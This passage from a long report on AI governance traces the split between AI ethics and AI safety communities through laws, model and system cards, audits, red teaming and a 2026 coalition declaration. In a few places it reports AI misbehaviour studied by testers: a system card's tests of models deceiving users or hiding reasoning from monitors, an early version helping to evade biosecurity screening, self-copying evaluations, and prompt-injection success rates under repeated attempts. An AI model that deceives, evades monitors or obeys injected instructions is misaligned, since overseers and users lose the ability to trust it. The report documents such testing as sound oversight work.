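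SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report danger, a protection Gebru called for when she lost her job at Google. But the protection covers only staff whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and only when they disclose a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. It therefore would not have protected a researcher who objected to the suppression of a paper on biased language models.

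The laws also differ in how many businesses they affect. SB 53 regulates a few very rich developers, and according to its preamble, the major ones had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Colorado's act applied to ordinary employers, landlords and lenders, though it exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from some of the paperwork if they did not train the software on their own data. Far more companies therefore had a reason to oppose it.

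### The turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty and civil rights programme, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it. In February, at the Paris successor to the Bletchley summit, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

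On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the 2023 promise to examine bias was never a high priority. In June the institute's American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

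Trump then reversed the rights agenda. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, the legal theory behind most complaints about biased algorithms. In July he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes efforts to promote diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI". Within two years, Harris and Trump had both used the language of existential risk in arguments about race and sex.

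The July order cited a real case from 2024, when a Google image generator gave historical figures such as the American founders the wrong race, which suggests that its developers had overcorrected for bias. The order does not stop companies from comparing error rates by race and sex, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but its list of concepts to keep out of models includes intersectionality, the idea behind their method.

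Another executive order, in December 2025, criticized state AI laws and singled out Colorado's, on the ground that its ban on discriminatory impact might force models to give false answers. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats the order as the first step towards replacing state rules with a single federal policy.

### The rules at the end of 2026

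Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive, 2026). Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

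Legislators replaced the act within three weeks, with one vote against in the final Senate count and six in the House. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original, also sponsored its replacement. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct their data and request a human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). But the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A woman rejected by the hiring model can therefore request that a manager review her application,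 but the law does not require anyone to check whether the model rejects women more often than men.

The EU has kept its rights-based rules but postponed the largest part of them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The Commission explained that the technical standards companies need were not ready. The duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, have applied since August 2025. Some protections for individuals, such as the Act's ban on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their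 consent or material showing child abuse, starting on 2 December 2026 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Catastrophe-based laws have spread from California to New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require independent audits from 2028.

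Federal policy on catastrophic AI risk has been scaled back and is voluntary. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers may ask the government whether a model's cyberattack capabilities cross a classified threshold, and may give officials up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an analysis from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (CBCF), notes that the order does not mention civil rights. Federal agencies have also withdrawn their guidance on AI and discrimination. Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced a bill in December 2025 to ban AI systems with a disparate impact, but it has not become law.

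### Displacement and deregulation

The rights agenda has lost more than the catastrophe agenda, but evidence from the state legislatures suggests that fear of catastrophe was not the cause. Colorado gave up its discrimination law after opposition from businesses that would have had to comply, a governor worried about innovation, and a federal administration hostile to the idea of disparate impact. It did not do so to make room for a law on human extinction.

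Stricter rules on catastrophe also failed. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions. AI ethics researchers make a similar criticism of computing thresholds. A legislative committee called the bill's successor, SB 53, "very light-touch" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025)). Both states began with a duty of care and ended with a duty to disclose, and deregulation explains this better than rivalry between the ethics and safety communities does.

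Displacement better describes what happened inside the institutions that had promised to cover everything. The British institute stopped covering bias but continued to cover weapons and loss of control. The drafters of the European code took discrimination off the list of risks that every leading developer must assess. In these cases, Chen was right to fear that "safety" would become the frame for all AI policy and then shrink.

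Catastrophe-based rules probably survived better because they cost few companies anything and appeal to officials who worry about national security. Rights-based rules have the advantage that they never depended entirely on new laws. If California repealed SB 53, little would remain to make a developer disclose a dangerous model. Without Colorado's 2024 act, a job applicant can still sue an employer under Title VII, and Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. But unless someone has compared the software's results for men and women, an applicant may lack the evidence to tell whether she has a good case.

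## From model cards and audits to system cards and safety frameworks

Laws against discrimination and laws meant to prevent catastrophes both depend on written records. A rejected job applicant who claims sex discrimination needs test results broken down by sex, and California's SB 53 relies on the reports that developers publish with new models. Between 2018 and 2020, AI ethics researchers, several of them at Google, worked out what such records should contain. Leading developers later adopted part of the researchers' design and combined it with methods from computer security and safety engineering.

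### Datasheets, model cards and the internal audit

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that whoever assembles a data set should answer a standard list of questions about it, an idea they took from the data sheets that come with electronic components. The list has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), and covers motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reproduces many of them, such as who paid for the data and whether people supplied their details themselves.

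Another question on a datasheet is over what period the data were collected. Answering it for ProPublica's COMPAS file might have led someone to notice the faulty two-year follow-up sooner. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes a datasheet for COMPAS, written six years after ProPublica published the file, and datasheets for two other popular data sets. It uses shorter "data briefs" for the rest because full datasheets proved too laborious.

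*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that trained models come with a one- or two-page document called a model card. The card has nine parts, the most important of which gives the model's performance separately for each relevant group and for overlaps between groups, as the outside audit *Gender Shades* had done. Mitchell and colleagues made a card for Perspective API, software that rates how "toxic" an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", so a newspaper using it might have hidden harmless comments by gay readers. Version 5 did much better. Users had found the fault only after release, and Mitchell and colleagues argued that routinely making cards would help developers find such faults earlier.

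"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading ones. It therefore also recommends outside audits and adversarial testing.

Five of the nine people who wrote *Model Cards* also worked on the procedure that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed for auditing a product inside the company before release. Their invented example is a photo booth whose camera fires when the customer smiles. The audit has five stages:

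1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the booth is for, who might be harmed and which of the company's stated principles apply.
2. Mapping. They identify everyone involved and interview the engineers to learn how they actually made their decisions.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the paperwork, including datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, for example with older customers, and rate each failure by its likelihood and severity.
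5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs and file a record of the decision.

Raji and colleagues drew on practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Engineers in aerospace and medical devices use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through a design part by part and ask how each part could fail and how much damage that would do. AI ethics thus borrowed from safety engineering well before AI companies published safety frameworks. The weakness of an internal audit is that the auditors work for the company they are auditing. Within 13 months of the paper's presentation, Google had forced out two of its co-authors, Gebru and Mitchell.

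### How the documents reached frontier developers

In 2020 OpenAI published a short model card for GPT-3 and credited Mitchell and colleagues' paper as its inspiration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, also credits "the concepts of model cards and system cards". A system card covers a model and the safeguards around it, such as use policies and monitoring for abuse. Meta had used the term in 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts.

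OpenAI adopted the form of model documentation but not its openness. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Ethics researchers had asked for documentation to prevent harm, but OpenAI withheld these details partly on grounds of safety.

Both communities helped test GPT-4. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields from fairness and alignment to chemistry and nuclear risk. Many of them did "red teaming", a practice taken from security work in which testers attack a system as an opponent would. In the tests, some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and concluded that it probably could not yet.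 OpenAI acknowledged that its experts were mostly highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

Safety frameworks have a different origin. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, loosely modelling its levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed that December. A framework states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protection the company must then have in place. In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced that its model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release.

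Like a safety framework, Raji and colleagues' audit has a company test a product against its own standards before release. The resemblance probably comes from shared roots in safety engineering rather than direct borrowing. Both have the weakness that the company can rewrite those standards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

The documentation required by European law also resembles model cards. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) combined model cards and data cards with the documentation that the draft AI Act required. This shows that the two were compatible, but not that legislators had copied the cards, since EU product law had long required technical files for goods such as machinery. Under the code of practice, developers of general-purpose models fill in a standard form for regulators, who can also see how the developer looked for bias in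 its data. Developers of the most powerful models must also write a safety framework and a risk report for each model.

The Act also requires a public summary of training data, which has produced information that the voluntary cards omit. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. The card for the earlier GPT-5.6 at least listed the kinds of source, including the public internet, business partners and users. The summary that OpenAI published for Europe shows that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than a million hours each of audio and video.

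### The nine parts, 2018 and 2026

One of the example cards from Mitchell and colleagues describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The table compares this card with the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

| Part of a model card | Smile detector, 2018 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of network | Release date, dated corrections, an outline of the training method |
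| Intended use | Fun with photographs, descriptions for blind people; not for reading emotions | Mostly rules about what the model should refuse |
| Factors | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting named as relevant | Kind of harm, kind of attack, whether the user is under 18 |
| Metrics | Four error rates | Share of responses that are safe, share of attacks resisted |
| Evaluation data | A public set of celebrity photographs | Mainly difficult cases drawn from users' conversations |
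| Training data | The same public set | One sentence |
| Quantitative analyses | Errors by gender, by age and by both together | Scores by model and kind of harm, with separate tests for under-18s |
| Ethical considerations | The people pictured are public figures | Tests for dangerous abilities, and the safeguards against them |
| Caveats | No data on skin type; gender treated as binary | An absence of observed failures does not prove reliability |

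OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, keeps the version history, metrics and caveats of a model card, and some of the caveats are frank. It also includes much that a smile detector did not need, such as tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or hides its reasoning from monitors, and chapters on its ability to improve AI systems and on how attackers might misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, contributed some of the results. Even sceptical readers find this useful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed commentary, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. The cards vary between companies, though. Mowshowitz's earlier review, *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card "a light read" beside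 Anthropic's.

Comparisons between groups of people have nearly disappeared from system cards. None of the first nine chapters that OpenAI lists for the GPT-6 Astra card is on bias or fairness. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, still had a short section on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The GPT-6 Astra card does report results for under-18s, but they measure whether the model follows stricter rules for teenagers, such as avoiding romantic role play, and not whether it helps them as well as it helps adults.

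One reason is that a general-purpose model has no fixed task. Engineers can count how often a smile detector misses smiles among older men, but no equivalent list of errors exists for a system that drafts contracts and diagnoses rashes. This difficulty is only a partial excuse, since OpenAI did compare GPT-4's performance across languages in 2023. The GPT-4 card also stated that anyone using the model to allocate jobs or other opportunities should carefully check its performance across groups, which left the work to the customer. At that time OpenAI's policies prohibited using its models to give health advice, whereas the GPT-6 Astra card has a chapter on health. A model card in the original sense would report whether the advice is equally good for men and women, or for patients who write in Bengali and in English.

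The newer metrics also measure a different kind of failure, so a company can do well on them and badly on the older ones, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times still has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Security testers have to worry about that one success, whereas an auditor of the smile detector wants to know which customers suffer most of its ordinary mistakes.

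### Whether documentation and audits work

Model cards have spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards, and notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. But developers often fill them in badly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards on the site and found that developers most often described the training and most often left out the environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads rose moderately. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also found a wide gap between the original proposal and what developers write, and tested a tool that prompts them to complete the ethics section.

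*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the cards serve engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that those people would use the cards to seek redress. A job applicant rejected by a hiring model is unlikely to know which model it was, so even an excellent card does not help her unless the employer has to identify the model.

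The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

The scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers asked companies for reports, and some disclosed new information in reply. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies. Still, scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. The index uses system cards as evidence. For GPT-4, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* quotes the card on how the company filtered out erotic text, but gives no point for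 the data's copyright status, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Disclosure doesn't oblige anyone to act. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), by Abeba Birhane, Deborah Raji and three colleagues, compares audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaigners, academics and consultants, and finds that only some led to accountability. Whether an audit did so depended on its design and the institutions around it as well as its findings. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their software, but courts and jails went on buying COMPAS after ProPublica's analysis, and no authority had to respond to the findings.

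A legal duty is not enough by itself either. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and race. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Briana Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits on the websites of only 18. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell which of the others were exempt and which were ignoring the law.

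### Invited testers and the safe harbour

Frontier developers now invite outsiders to test models before release, and their findings can change the product. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to one model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong people. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection.

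SecureBio could do this because OpenAI gave it access. An uninvited tester has far less protection. Testers have to try to make a model misbehave, but many companies' terms of service forbid this, and a company can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. Buolamwini and Gebru could audit face software as ordinary customers, but a similar audit of a chatbot may violate its terms of service.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a remedy with legal and technical parts in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules that security researchers use for reporting flaws. They would also protect testers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for testers or by offering an independent appeal against suspension. The idea came from computer security, where many firms already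 promise not to sue people who report bugs.

The proposal suited both communities because researchers testing a model for racial bias are bound by the same contract as those testing whether it helps with weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor helped write it, along with specialists in breaking models' safeguards. Raji signed the accompanying open letter, which eventually gathered more than 350 signatures. People could sign without agreeing about extinction, so the letter is a good example of the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended.

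Some companies offer protection for certain kinds of research, but the industry has no common safe harbour. In October 2024 American copyright officials refused to exempt AI testers from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the obstacles the testers described came mainly from companies' terms of service. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone and following the company's rules for disclosing flaws. But because the chapter's list of mandatory risks leaves out discrimination, an evaluator testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge has a clearer claim to protection than one testing it for racial bias.

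### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois will be the first U.S. state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement should be easier to enforce than New York City's hiring law has been, because few companies train frontier models and a missing audit will be obvious.

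The quality of the audits will depend on who pays the auditors, what records they can see and what standard they apply. If they check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, the developer can pass by promising little. Auditors will also need the evidence collected in Raji and colleagues' third stage, including records of decisions that the developer's staff are making now.

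## Joint organisations and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The people who signed the safe-harbour letter asked AI companies for a promise, but they did not have to work together afterwards. Since 2024, members of both communities have also tried to form lasting alliances. Stuart Russell leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the Future of Life Institute has recruited unions, churches and conservative broadcasters to support the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which sets out how AI should be governed.

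### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Russell's association, IASEAI, grew out of disappointment with what followed the Bletchley summit. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined it, progress towards international cooperation stalled, and in May 2024 a committee under Russell set out to create a global voice for civil society. The association became a non-profit that November. By January 2026 it had 136 affiliated organisations, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

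The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before that year's AI summit. Hinton gave a keynote, according to SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, recommends a presentation by Kate Crawford and the journalist Maria Ressa. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, also spoke. Less than two years earlier, Hinton had said that the concerns of Google's earlier critics were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* describes the same sense of urgency in his remarks and Mitchell's, though they may not have been talking about the same danger. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

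People from both fields can share a programme without working on the same problem, as they did at the Partnership on AI. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the association's sessions or papers treat the two subjects together. Its working group on transparency and the "right to know" could address both. A refugee might want to know why an algorithm denied her aid, and a city might want to know whether a nearby laboratory is training a model that could help make a virus. Both need a legal right to information, but the refugee needs the reasons for one decision, while the city needs the laboratory's test results.

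Some of the association's funding has come from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute gave it $1.85 million in February 2025 and a further $1.95 million in July 2026, which the institute also describes as general support.

### From one demand to thirty-three principles

The first signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to ban superintelligence included Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. They could sign for very different reasons because the statement made only one demand, but this was also a weakness. Futurism's *Steves Unite* objected that the statement left out harms that existing chatbots and image generators were already causing, such as sexual images of people made without their consent and worsened mental health crises.

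The institute's next statement covered much more. Max Tegmark invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that company representatives eventually dominate such events because of their companies' size and money. At Asilomar in 2017, by contrast, company researchers had helped choose the principles, and Altman and Musk had endorsed them.

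Asilomar's organisers had kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. In New Orleans, 94 per cent approved even the least popular position. The institute had chosen the guests, and Hardin (2026) says in its press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, that participants in several workshops wrote the text before the New Orleans group ratified it, so the level of agreement is less surprising. Even so, few political meetings of 2026 could have got Bannon's allies and the Progressive Democrats of America to agree on 33 principles.

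The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. The backers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. Russell, Bengio and staff of the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed from the safety side. By 5 December the website showed totals of 908 people and 313 organisations, although the list repeats some names.

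### Where the principles come from

The declaration groups its principles under five headings: human control of AI, concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal freedom, and companies' responsibility for harm. The table instead sorts the principles by who had been asking for them.

| Agenda | Principles |
|---|---|
| Mainly AI safety (8) | Human control; meaningful human control; no superintelligence race; off-switch; no reckless architectures; independent oversight; no societal lock-in; no enfeeblement |
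| Mainly AI ethics (9) | Honesty about capabilities; trustworthiness; data rights; psychological privacy; no liability shield; no regulatory capture; democratic authority over major transitions; no monopolies; no corporate welfare |
| Both (5) | Developer liability; criminal liability for executives; independent safety standards; failure transparency; labels on AI-generated content |
| Mainly families, churches, unions and consumer groups (11) | Family and community bonds; child protection; right to grow; testing chatbots before release; no deceptive identity; no behavioural addiction; no AI personhood; liberty; shared prosperity; genuine value creation; AI loyalty |

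Some principles could go in a different row. "Meaningful human control", for example, would also help a defendant whose judge wants to overrule a COMPAS score. But the rough balance between the first two rows and the size of the last one do not depend on these choices.

The principle of "failure transparency" shows how the institute's thinking had changed since Asilomar. The Asilomar version said that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The 2026 version adds that they should be able to find out who is responsible, which is close to what Gebru and her co-authors demanded in reply to the pause letter. The ban on addictive design includes "sycophantic validation", so it would apply to flattering chatbots, which Colorado's 2024 act and California's SB 53 largely do not cover.

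The declaration's 33 principles, unlike the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, do not mention discrimination, bias, race or sex. The declaration's website mentions the subject only in a supplementary statement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation. The statement warns of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asks officials to protect workers' civil rights. If a hiring model wrongly rejected women, they could appeal to the principle that developers are liable for defects, but only if a court agreed that unequal treatment is a defect.

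### Who signed and who stayed away

The declaration's signatories include Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the Signal messaging app; Darío Maestro, legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police face recognition; and Mike Kubzansky, head of Omidyar Network, which has long funded AI ethics.

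The published signatories do not include Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini or Crawford. None of them appears to have given a reason, and they may not have refused to sign. Gebru's other statements suggest why she might refuse. She considers superintelligence a fantasy that helps billionaires, so in her view a campaign to ban it would spread the fantasy. She also distrusts the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation.

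Many critics of the industry also have their own campaigns. AI researchers, journalists and critical scholars published *The AI Resist List*, which describes the leading companies as "empires" and promotes community alternatives. A coalition assembled by the AI Now Institute includes the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, MediaJustice, and groups concerned with pollution and workers' rights. Leaders of two coalition members, the Economic Security Project and the campaign group Ekō, also signed the declaration.

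Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed the declaration, and his name is among the four at the top of its website. He had not signed the superintelligence statement, whose demand for a ban the declaration repeats, and about two weeks after that statement he had announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in a version dated to the New Orleans meeting of 26–28 January, explains how he could sign, since it states that signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

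### What the alliance costs

A critic from the rights side can argue that the declaration left out discrimination to win conservative support. Trump, whom Bannon once advised, has ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, so a principle against biased software might have driven some supporters away. But the Asilomar principles also left out discrimination, and no conservative movement had helped to write them, so the institute's own priorities may explain the omission just as well. Conservative support also doesn't always require silence about race, since Jim Jordan joined Democrats in 2019 in criticising police face recognition after Buolamwini's testimony.

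Catherine Bracy, who heads TechEquity, a progressive Californian group, attended the meeting and thinks her side should learn from it. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that terms such as "algorithmic bias" mean little emotionally to most people, and that conservatives do better by talking about children, marriage and dignity at work. She had never met 97 per cent of the people in the room, including a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot, and found them "remarkably aligned". Her advice is sensible for slogans, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A campaigner can describe a biased hiring model through one rejected applicant's story, but a law against such bias must still require somebody to compare results by group, and the declaration doesn't include that requirement.

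The second objection is that these allies have little in common beyond a shared enemy. The coalition's rhetoric partly supports this. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and families, and the declaration's preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The dated version links to Altman's essay *The Merge*, about people merging with machines. In 2024, Gebru and Torres made a similar charge against the AGI movement, in which they included the longtermists around the Future of Life Institute. The institute's critics and its new allies now oppose some of the same people, but Toscano wants to defend the traditional family, while Gebru wants to defend the marginalised.

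A shared opponent often helps allies block a measure, such as a bill that would shield AI companies from lawsuits, but it helps much less when they have to design a rule. Safety campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence will probably need a treaty with China, which nationalists in the coalition may distrust. Unions want the law to strengthen collective bargaining, but some of their conservative allies do not.

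The organisers reply that other disputes can wait. Javorsky told Nguyen that participants kept saying that if they got AI wrong, "We will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues". Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people of every party oppose. Tegmark gives a more positive reason for the alliance. In AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), he describes a "race to replace" people, in which superintelligence could by definition take every human job. On that account, a teacher worried about her work and a researcher worried about extinction oppose the same project.

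That argument persuades people who already believe that control of advanced AI decides everything else. An ethics researcher can answer that discrimination isn't one of the "other issues" for a man wrongly arrested because of a face match. In the institute's survey of 1,004 likely voters, 80 per cent preferred strong human oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But the principles contained nothing on discrimination for the pollsters to test, so the survey can't show whether adding a principle on it would have reduced support.

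### From declaration to campaign and lawsuit

In February 2026 the institute began an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre has since helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, and three others. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations, and its steering committee includes Omidyar Network and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Its members plan to coordinate policy, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", develop campaign messages, work with countries other than the United States and China, and increase demand for better products. They are planning a permanent organisation, which a declaration can't provide, but they have yet to settle the details of "fair".

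On 15 September the Future of Life Institute organised a Pro-Human Assembly. The line-up, which Curi (2026) published in *Scoop* the day before, included Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had warned of extinction. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, was also due to speak. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Such a trade can divide a coalition even when its members share an opponent, because it gives one group what it wants at another's expense.

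On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits took the alliance's case to court, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

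The lawsuit uses a method Gebru recommends, applying existing law to companies, to pursue safety campaigners' goal of halting the most powerful systems. The plaintiffs also don't need the two communities to agree about extinction. They can argue that the companies' conduct is unfair either because executives are developing and selling something they think could kill their customers, or because executives don't believe their own warnings and have misled the public, as Bender and Gebru suspect.

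A court may still find the claim too speculative. Under California's main unfair-competition statute, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the feared harm lies in the future. The state's supreme court has allowed an organisation to count staff time it diverted to fight a harmful practice as such a loss, which may help. A successful claim could also give other executives a reason to keep quiet, because lawyers could use their warnings as evidence against their companies. Both communities would then know less about the dangers that companies see in their own products.

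## What publication data show about the separation

At the second conference of Stuart Russell's association, in 2026, Roytburg and Miller presented a study of co-authorship and concluded that ethics and safety researchers rarely work together. In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields' papers are growing more alike. Counting publications gives a fairer picture than quoting each community's angriest members, but the results depend heavily on what researchers count and how.

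### How to map a field

The choice of papers limits what a co-authorship study can find. Silva and Oduro collected main-track papers from ten conferences, and only 2.5 per cent of those papers came from ethics conferences. A researcher who starts from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES gets whatever those conferences accept, technical or not. LessWrong posts rarely enter such collections because they lack standard records of authors and abstracts.

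The researchers then label each paper as ethics or safety, based on its words, where it appeared or a reading of it, and link any two people who have written a paper together. Some give less weight to links from papers with many authors. *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students, weights each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. A paper by two people creates one link of strength 1, and a paper by 26 people creates 325 links of strength 0.2.

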